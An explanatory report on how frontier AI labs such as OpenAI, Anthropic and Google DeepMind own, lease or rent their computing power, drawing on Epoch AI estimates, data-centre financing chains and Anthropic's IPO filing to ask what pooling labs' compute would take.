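# Who controls the computing power of frontier AI labs, and what it would take to pool it

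## What does it mean to own, rent or control AI compute?

In the AI industry, compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house and power them. The chips are called accelerators, and the best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, may use hundreds of thousands of them at once, yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that cloud companies supply the vast majority of what both labs use. Most of these suppliers are hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle is counted too). Others are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips.

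A lab can largely decide for itself whether to share its code or trained models. To hand over rented chips, it may first need the agreement of a landlord, lender or guarantor, and a supplier may be free to withdraw. Proposals to merge rival labs' efforts into one project often assume that each lab's compute is its own to hand over. Pooling compute means placing it under one body that decides what it is used for, and what that would take depends on what rights a lab holds when it is said to "have" a gigawatt of compute.

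### How compute is measured

AI chips differ in speed, so counting them can mislead. Epoch AI instead measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so two fleets with the same total can still differ in memory or networking, and therefore in the tasks they suit.

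Companies often announce data centres in gigawatts of electrical power, but the figure depends on what they count. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. "IT power" falls between the two, because it includes all the computing equipment but not the cooling. Vantage, the developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the site's total power at about 2 gigawatts.

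The amount of computing per gigawatt also varies. Epoch AI projects 1.0 million H100-equivalents for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, and 4.2 million for the 2 gigawatts in Shackelford County, which should be complete in late 2028. The Shackelford County projection is two and a half times as high per gigawatt because Epoch AI assumes that later chips will use power more efficiently.

### The layers of one data centre

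The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme that involves OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It illustrates how many companies can be involved in providing a model's computing power, starting with the land.

Lancium, a developer of power infrastructure, owns the land and the electrical installations, according to *Lancium*, an entry in Baxtel's data centre directory. Lancium has its own financiers. The Spanish bank Santander underwrote a loan to the company, according to Wilson (2025) in *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*. Nvidia has since agreed to invest $2 billion, and another $1 billion as Lancium secures more power, according to Vaughan, Pau and Liu in *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm*.

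Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, leases land from Lancium and constructs the buildings, eight of them for Stargate. It works through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds of the asset manager Blue Owl, as Crusoe (2025) announced. The venture borrowed much of the money. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) reports loans of $2.3 billion from JPMorgan for the first phase and $7.1 billion from a JPMorgan-led group of lenders for the second.

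Oracle rents the buildings, fills them with its own servers and runs those servers for OpenAI to use. TechSpot put Oracle's planned spending on Nvidia chips for the site at about $40 billion. According to Baxtel, Oracle said in September 2026 that it had six of the eight buildings.

OpenAI's access to the chips in Abilene depends on a chain of agreements: a land lease between Lancium and Crusoe, a building lease between Crusoe's venture and Oracle, and a compute contract between Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan in March 2026 to expand the campus, and Microsoft leased the two extra buildings next door from Crusoe instead.

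Anthropic's arrangements at Lake Mariner, a site of the developer TeraWulf, split the layers differently. TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which supplies the space to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A separate company, AI XPV Platform, owns the TPUs for Lake Mariner and four sister sites. It is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold particular assets and the debt used to buy them. Google and Broadcom, the chip company that supplies TPU systems with Google, each provide a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if the party that owes the payments stops paying.

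| Layer | Abilene | Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Lancium | TeraWulf, as developer |
| Building | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Project companies of TeraWulf |
| Servers and chips | Oracle | AI XPV Platform |
| Operator | Oracle | Fluidstack |
| Tenant that uses the compute | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Lenders | Santander (land and power); JPMorgan and others (buildings) | Institutional investors (buildings); Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and banks (chips) |

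### Ways to obtain compute

A lab can buy chips outright, but few have done so on a large scale. Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major pure AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $482 million on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, its signed leases that had not yet started grew to about $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus.

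A lab can lease chips, a building, or both. Anthropic, for example, is leasing TPUs from AI XPV Platform for five years. A lab that leases a building settles separately whose chips go inside. In August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The same month Anthropic announced a partnership with two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC. The investors will own a new platform that develops data centres and leases them to Anthropic on long terms (Macquarie, 2026).

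Anthropic calls its version of this approach Anthropic Direct. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres, though "own" is a loose description of the arrangement. Anthropic gets a dedicated facility and a direct contract for the chips, and depends less on cloud companies that compete with it.

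Most of the labs' compute has come through a third route, cloud services. The customer pays for computing capacity, and the provider handles the chips, building and power. The provider doesn't have to own all the capacity it sells. Microsoft, for example, gets some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

Finally, a lab inside a larger company receives an allotment of compute from its parent. Google DeepMind does not lease Google's TPUs, but it cannot count on using all of them, because Google divides them among DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers. Estimates of what Google owns therefore do not show how much DeepMind can use. Epoch AI similarly warns that its ownership data credit rented compute to the cloud company and do not apply a strict legal test of ownership.

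### Six kinds of control

"Who controls these chips?" has at least six different answers, and for a rented fleet they usually name different parties.

*Legal title* is ownership in the ordinary sense. The holder can sell the chips, pledge them for a loan or keep them when a lease runs out. Oracle holds title in Abilene, and AI XPV Platform holds it for Anthropic's leased TPUs. Title can matter little from day to day, since a special-purpose vehicle trains no models and uses the TPUs only to earn rent.

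*Physical possession* belongs to whoever runs the site, holds the keys and can switch off the power. This is normally the operator, who may not own any of the equipment there.

A lab that rents chips is really paying for *the power to choose what they run*. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs at several providers, and the providers don't choose the jobs. But this power has limits. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need chips for their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

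*The power to end the arrangement* varies widely between contracts. OpenAI's Ohio lease has a term of 20 years. SpaceX disclosed a cloud agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial commentary by capefearadvisors. Even if a lab can choose all its own workloads under a contract like that, its control is secure for only three months.

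*A creditor's claim* goes unused as long as the payments arrive. The TPU racks are collateral for the $34.5 billion that investors committed to lend to AI XPV Platform, and if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom, which today neither owns nor operates the racks, could then decide who uses them.

*State power* affects all the rest. US export controls limit which Nvidia and AMD chips Chinese companies can lawfully buy. US law also requires suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of their other contracts. Local authorities can restrict data centres too. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

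### When does renting count as a lease?

The US accounting standard ASC 842 sets a precise test for what counts as a lease, though lawyers and journalists use the word loosely. A company that leases equipment must record the right to use it as an asset and the payments due as a liability, so whether a contract counts as a lease affects what labs disclose about their compute. The test is also useful for thinking about pooling, because it separates control over particular machines from a claim to a quantity of computing.

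Under the standard, a lease is a contract that gives the customer the right to control the use of identified property, plant or equipment for a period of time in exchange for payment. BDO, an accounting firm, breaks this down into an identified asset and two rights that the customer must hold throughout the period:

- the right to obtain substantially all of the economic benefits from the asset's use;
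- the right to direct that use.

A contract can identify an asset explicitly, such as by serial number, or implicitly, if only one particular asset could fulfil the contract. A share of an asset's capacity that is not physically distinct counts as an identified asset only if it is substantially all of that capacity. The standard does not define "substantially all" as a percentage, and companies may use 90% as the threshold, according to *4 Steps to Identify a Lease Under ASC 842*, a guide from the software vendor Occupier.

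An asset is not identified if the supplier has a substantive right to substitute another one. According to Crunchafi, another vendor of accounting software, the right is substantive only if the supplier can in practice make the swap throughout the period and would gain economically from doing so. A right to replace a defective part is not enough.

A contract can restrict how an asset is used and still be a lease. In an example from Thomson Reuters, a customer who decides where a truck goes, when, and with what cargo still directs its use, even though the contract forbids carrying explosives.

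In a hypothetical dedicated-campus deal, a lab contracts for six years to use 100,000 accelerators, listed by serial number, in one building. The owner's staff guard the building, run the cooling and replace failed boards. The lab takes all of the computing time and schedules every job, subject to a clause against unlawful uses. The contract is a lease, even though the lab doesn't own the chips or control access to the building, because it covers specific chips that the owner can't swap for others at its convenience, and the lab gets all the benefit of those chips and decides what they are used for.

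Now suppose the same lab spends the same money over the same six years on a general cloud service. The provider has a million accelerators in the region and promises the lab the use of 100,000 at any time. The provider decides which ones, moves jobs between machines when that saves it money, and gives idle chips to other customers. The lab still writes the programs and chooses when to run them, but this contract is for a service because there is no identified asset. The lab gets a tenth of the fleet's capacity, which is far from substantially all of it, and the provider can substitute chips freely and profits when it does. Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset* explains that the customer in such a contract does not have the right to control the use of an asset.

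A contract's label does not determine whether it contains a lease. If the provider's region held only 105,000 accelerators and the provider could not move the work elsewhere, the lab's 100,000 would be about 95% of the capacity, and the "cloud service" might well contain a lease. Deloitte gives the smaller example of a hosting agreement that runs on a dedicated server. Anthropic's prospectus contains both kinds of commitment. At 30 June 2026, the company had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, as well as leases that had not yet started. These two measures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

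The lab on the dedicated campus could at least identify the machines it would contribute to a pool. The cloud customer has only the provider's promise of capacity, and the provider would have to agree to honour that promise for someone else. Passing the accounting standard's test for a lease doesn't give a lab the right to transfer that lease to another party. That right depends on the contract and the law that governs it.

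## How much of their compute do frontier labs own?

Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Three other frontier labs, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, belong to companies that own large fleets of chips. Each lab gets most of its chips from its parent company, but shares the fleet with the parent's other businesses and sometimes with paying customers, including the lab's rivals.

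Labs rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so most public figures are estimates. Epoch AI publishes two sets, one for the companies that own AI chips and one for the labs that use them.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI released its data on chip owners in April 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei that buyers acquired between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it roughly estimates the number of chips sold, mainly from the vendors' revenue, and then divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and seldom names them. But Nvidia discloses that large cloud providers, a group that seems to exclude Meta, account for about half of its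 data centre revenue. Epoch AI combines this with analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to estimate each buyer's share. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

On these estimates, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI puts the five companies' combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

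In April 2026, Epoch AI put that share at about two-thirds. Around the same time, it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the error at around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. If the total falls from 21 million to 20 million and the share's 14 million stays the same, the share rises from two-thirds to 70%, so the correction would explain most of the difference.

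The data on users followed on 9 September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much compute five US labs had for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI left out Chinese labs because its research had not yet covered them, not because it considers them less important.

The same chip can appear in both datasets. A Trainium chip in Indiana counts as Amazon's in the data on owners and as Anthropic's in the data on users, so adding the shares from the two datasets would count some chips twice.

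| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

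The SpaceXAI row comes from the methodology. The launch announcement had 615,000, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000.

The intervals come from Monte Carlo models. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws a value for every input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the median of the results, and the interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The researchers choose the input ranges partly by guesswork, so an interval can be too narrow if they misjudge an input.

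Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that estimates of how many Nvidia chips two companies own both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If that total is wrong, both estimates move in the same direction, so the company with the higher estimate may well own more chips even if the two intervals overlap.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the 2025 figure into compute, Epoch AI has to determine what the gigawatts measure and which chips they power.

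It assumes that OpenAI most likely meant IT power, which leaves out cooling. It gives this reading a probability of 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases the 1.9 gigawatts cover the whole facility, and the model divides them by a factor between 1.1 and 1.7 to get down to IT power. On average this barely matters, and the median adjustment is 0.99. Epoch AI also allows for rounding (the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower) and for errors in OpenAI's own total, which it suspects is slightly low. That second adjustment has a median of 1.04:

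1,900 megawatts × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 megawatts of IT power

The 90% interval at this stage runs from 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

Through 2025 OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips. It reportedly rented most of its hardware on long contracts, so chips that arrived in 2023 were probably still in use two years later. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China, allowing about three months for installation.

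The mix matters because newer chips do more computing per watt. An H100, with its share of the server and other IT equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. One megawatt can run about 690 of them, which is 690 H100-equivalents by definition. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet contained both generations and some older A100s. The model's results imply an average of roughly 890 per megawatt:

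1,950 megawatts × 890 ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents

If OpenAI's figure covered whole facilities, the answer would be just over 1 million. Epoch AI finds that surprisingly low, which is one reason it prefers the other reading.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025, then divides by the price of renting an H100-equivalent. The result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents (with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million), only 6% below the estimate from power.

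This match is good evidence for the conversion, because one method depends on watts and the other on rental prices. The estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100-equivalents based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while annual spending has to be turned into a rate for a single day.

Nvidia's annual report also contains a hint of OpenAI's size. One "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia would record the chips as sales to the cloud companies, so a lab can account for a large part of the demand for chips and own hardly any.

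### Anthropic: a figure from its rival

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a less reliable source, an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Quartz reported that OpenAI used the comparison to argue that it had a structural lead, at a time when both companies were moving towards a stock market listing. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, and it was describing another company's data centres. Epoch AI allows for this by giving a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

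Anthropic's fleet is also more varied. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips drew about 52% of its power and provide around 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia chips and TPUs drew the rest and provide about 977 per megawatt. The blended average is 865 per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts (the median of the range) gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The exact mix has a modest effect, as raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

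Other evidence suggests the memo was roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably also serves Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. The model implies a little over 800,000 four months earlier, and Amazon was adding more in the meantime.

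Spending fits the memo's power estimates less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of use. Trainium chips and TPUs are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI mentions that a difference in accounting could also explain the gap, but doesn't reach a conclusion.

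For the end of 2024 there is no power figure, and Epoch AI uses spending alone. It estimates that Anthropic was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

If both estimates are right, Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025.

Its suppliers owned nearly all of that compute. But Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that some of the newest TPUs belong to AI XPV Platform, the special-purpose vehicle that leases them to Anthropic. Counting every TPU as Google's worked for 2025, but it would now give the wrong owner for those TPUs.

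### Models that run on a partner's cloud

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the labs themselves or from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. It is debatable whether the chips that the cloud companies use to run these models count as the lab's compute. The lab may earn money from them, much as it does from its own service, but it usually earns less and may have no operational control. For example, OpenAI might not be able to move chips from serving Microsoft's customers to its own research.

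When a cloud company sells access to a lab's models, Epoch AI uses the lab's own accounting to decide whether to count the chips as the lab's. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, and OpenAI now gets no share of that revenue. Anthropic pays for the compute, books the full revenue and then passes part of it to the cloud company, so Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's.

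Microsoft's use of OpenAI models could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total compute. Anthropic reportedly passed $360 million to cloud companies in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers roughly $1 billion of sales through them. It concludes that these sales took up about 10% of Anthropic's compute, since research and training used most of the rest. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put the addition higher, at roughly 25%.

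In the published estimates, Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Leaving out the partners' services for both labs lowers this to about 62%, and including them for both could lower it to 55%. The published comparison therefore somewhat overstates Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's, although the uncertainty in the power figures is larger than this effect.

For pooling, a lab's operational control over the chips it uses matters more than how they appear in its accounts. A lab can't contribute chips it has no power to redirect, even if it pays for them.

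### Labs inside companies that own chips

Google owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI uses. Epoch AI is unsure what share of Google's compute goes to Google DeepMind, so it is unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI starts from 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimates that 69% were up and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Much of that half goes to outside customers, Anthropic among them. Some of it comes back to DeepMind's account, because Google Cloud also sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI puts DeepMind-related work at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

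(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

46% × 3.42 million ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

The 35% and the 57% are largely guesswork, as Epoch AI admits, and account for much of the wide interval. The evidence is mixed. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category of expenses that consists mainly of shared AI research. OpenAI's whole research and development budget was larger, at $19 billion, but Google's own chips cost it less, so DeepMind could plausibly have had more compute for research than OpenAI did. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of all Google's compute. But if half of Google's compute serves the cloud business, that would leave only about 10% for advertising, search, translation and maps.

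Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its AI lab has to compete for chips with the company's recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads each user sees. These models now use the same transformer design as chatbots, and Meta credits them with much of its recent growth. In early 2025 the company said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Later that year it hired AI researchers at great expense and promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute".

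Outside analysts have estimated that roughly half of Meta's computing power goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%. Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.72 million were running, and the lab's share of those running comes to around 0.9 million.

Meta also rents compute. It signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius in 2025, but little of that capacity had arrived by December. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that in early 2026 Meta was still paying at most a third of its contract's eventual annual cost. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100-equivalents for rented chips, but gives a 25% chance that the true number was zero.

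SpaceXAI's compute is the simplest to estimate. At the end of 2025, the lab, then called xAI, used all the compute in its two Colossus data centres near Memphis, about 554,000 H100-equivalents. Other sites and rented capacity added perhaps 60,000. The interval is narrow because SpaceX has since disclosed chip counts in its stock market filings. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, so describing its compute as "owned by the lab" is a simplification.

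That arrangement lasted only until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. By mid-year, SpaceX's fleet had grown to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, starting in October. It agreed a smaller rental to Reflection AI, a start-up. These rentals leave less compute for SpaceXAI, although Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

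A lab inside a larger company has, in some ways, less secure access to compute than a lab that rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic have contracts with their suppliers, while DeepMind's allotment depends on Google's management. SpaceX has shown how quickly a parent company can find a better-paying use for its chips. The parent company would also have to agree to any pooling of its lab's compute, and it could choose how much of its fleet to count as the lab's.

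### Shares of the world's compute

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit or awaiting installation. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working; if it takes six, 12 million were. Epoch AI uses estimates of working chips to calculate the labs' shares, whereas the hyperscalers' 71% is a share of all chips sold.

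OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the working total, and OpenAI alone had 10–15%. Based on the September estimates, the two labs' combined 2.93 million H100-equivalents would be 18% of 16 million.

The five labs together used under half of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI. The medians in its later data add up to about 6.1 million out of 16 million, or 38%. If chips took six months to start running, that sum would be about half of the world's working compute, but Google and Meta would also have fewer chips running, so their labs' figures would fall too. It seems fairly safe to say that the labs' share was under half in 2025. The rest went to smaller labs, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommender systems, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other uses.

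Pooling all of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 would therefore still have left out most of the world's AI chips. Many of those chips belonged to the labs' suppliers and parent companies. CoreWeave alone had about 780,000 H100-equivalents running, more than SpaceXAI used, and it had customers besides OpenAI.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, less than any of the three largest US hyperscalers. Epoch AI puts their share at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a press report quoted by chipbriefing in *Weekly*. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least by the chips' official specifications.

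The Chinese figure leaves out two large sources, smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Official purchases of Nvidia chips since 2022 total about 400,000, so the smuggled ones may well outnumber them. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 14%.

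The largest Chinese sites also seem much smaller than the American ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Growth in 2026

The estimates for the five labs are almost a year old. Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but its documentation lists signs of rapid growth. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Since newer chips give more computing per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

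Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 1, and the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two additions would bring the estimate for Anthropic to almost 1.7 million by mid-2026, not counting its other suppliers. That is close to what OpenAI had six months earlier.

Anthropic's compute spending has probably risen even faster than its chip count. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. But the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reports in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* that Anthropic's third-quarter spending included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost significantly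 more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Converting the $10 billion into chips at ordinary long-term prices would therefore overestimate the number of chips.

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips is also growing quickly. It has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly of late, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

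These rates are in H100-equivalents, which may now understate the gains in inference. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. An estimate of a lab's H100-equivalents doesn't show how many customers the lab can serve.

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so its share of the world total has been rising. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast, and doubts that chip production could keep up with such growth for long without a dramatic change in the economy.

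OpenAI told investors in its April memo that it expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and that Anthropic would have seven or eight by the end of 2027. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, as the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He assumes that they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation. Even if he is right about who will use the chips, cloud companies and investors could still own most of them, as they do now.

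## What has Anthropic agreed with its suppliers?

Labs usually keep their compute contracts private. Anthropic had to describe its own in late 2026, because a US company must file a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The company amended it on 2 and 10 November, and again on 17 November with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its shares began trading two days later, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

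Most of the contract text is not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits attached to Anthropic's IPO filing. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud service contract. Anthropic also blacked out many commercial terms, such as the price of each group of chips. Outsiders know about the cloud contracts only from the company's own summary of how much it must pay, for how long, and when it can leave. Whether Anthropic may transfer its capacity to a pool depends on the unpublished text.

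### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic must pay each of its three main cloud providers a minimum sum "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). In the October filing the minimums were $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. A week later Anthropic raised the figure for Google to $121.3 billion, bringing the total to $276.2 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, its other very large cloud supplier, work differently.

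| Supplier | Sum | Period | Main chips | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May or June 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; undelivered capacity |
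| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

(Zinner gives May 2033 as the end of the Microsoft contract, and Sean gives June.)

Under the true-up provisions in the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion and get no computing for it.

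Sean calculates that the minimums, spread evenly over the contracts, come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or roughly $34 billion a year in total. In the third quarter of 2026, before the Microsoft contract had started, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of about $39 billion on all its compute and infrastructure. In April, Anthropic (2026) still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", but the yearly minimum for Google is now 50% higher than Amazon's. Anthropic can spend more than the minimums, so it may still end up spending more with Amazon.

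Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach (a serious violation) and doesn't fix it. The November amendments left these terms in place, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Weak demand for Anthropic's models wouldn't allow it to leave. On the reported terms, neither would deciding to join a pool or agreeing with other labs to train fewer models. Anthropic would have to keep paying, find someone to take over the payments, or persuade the supplier to release it.

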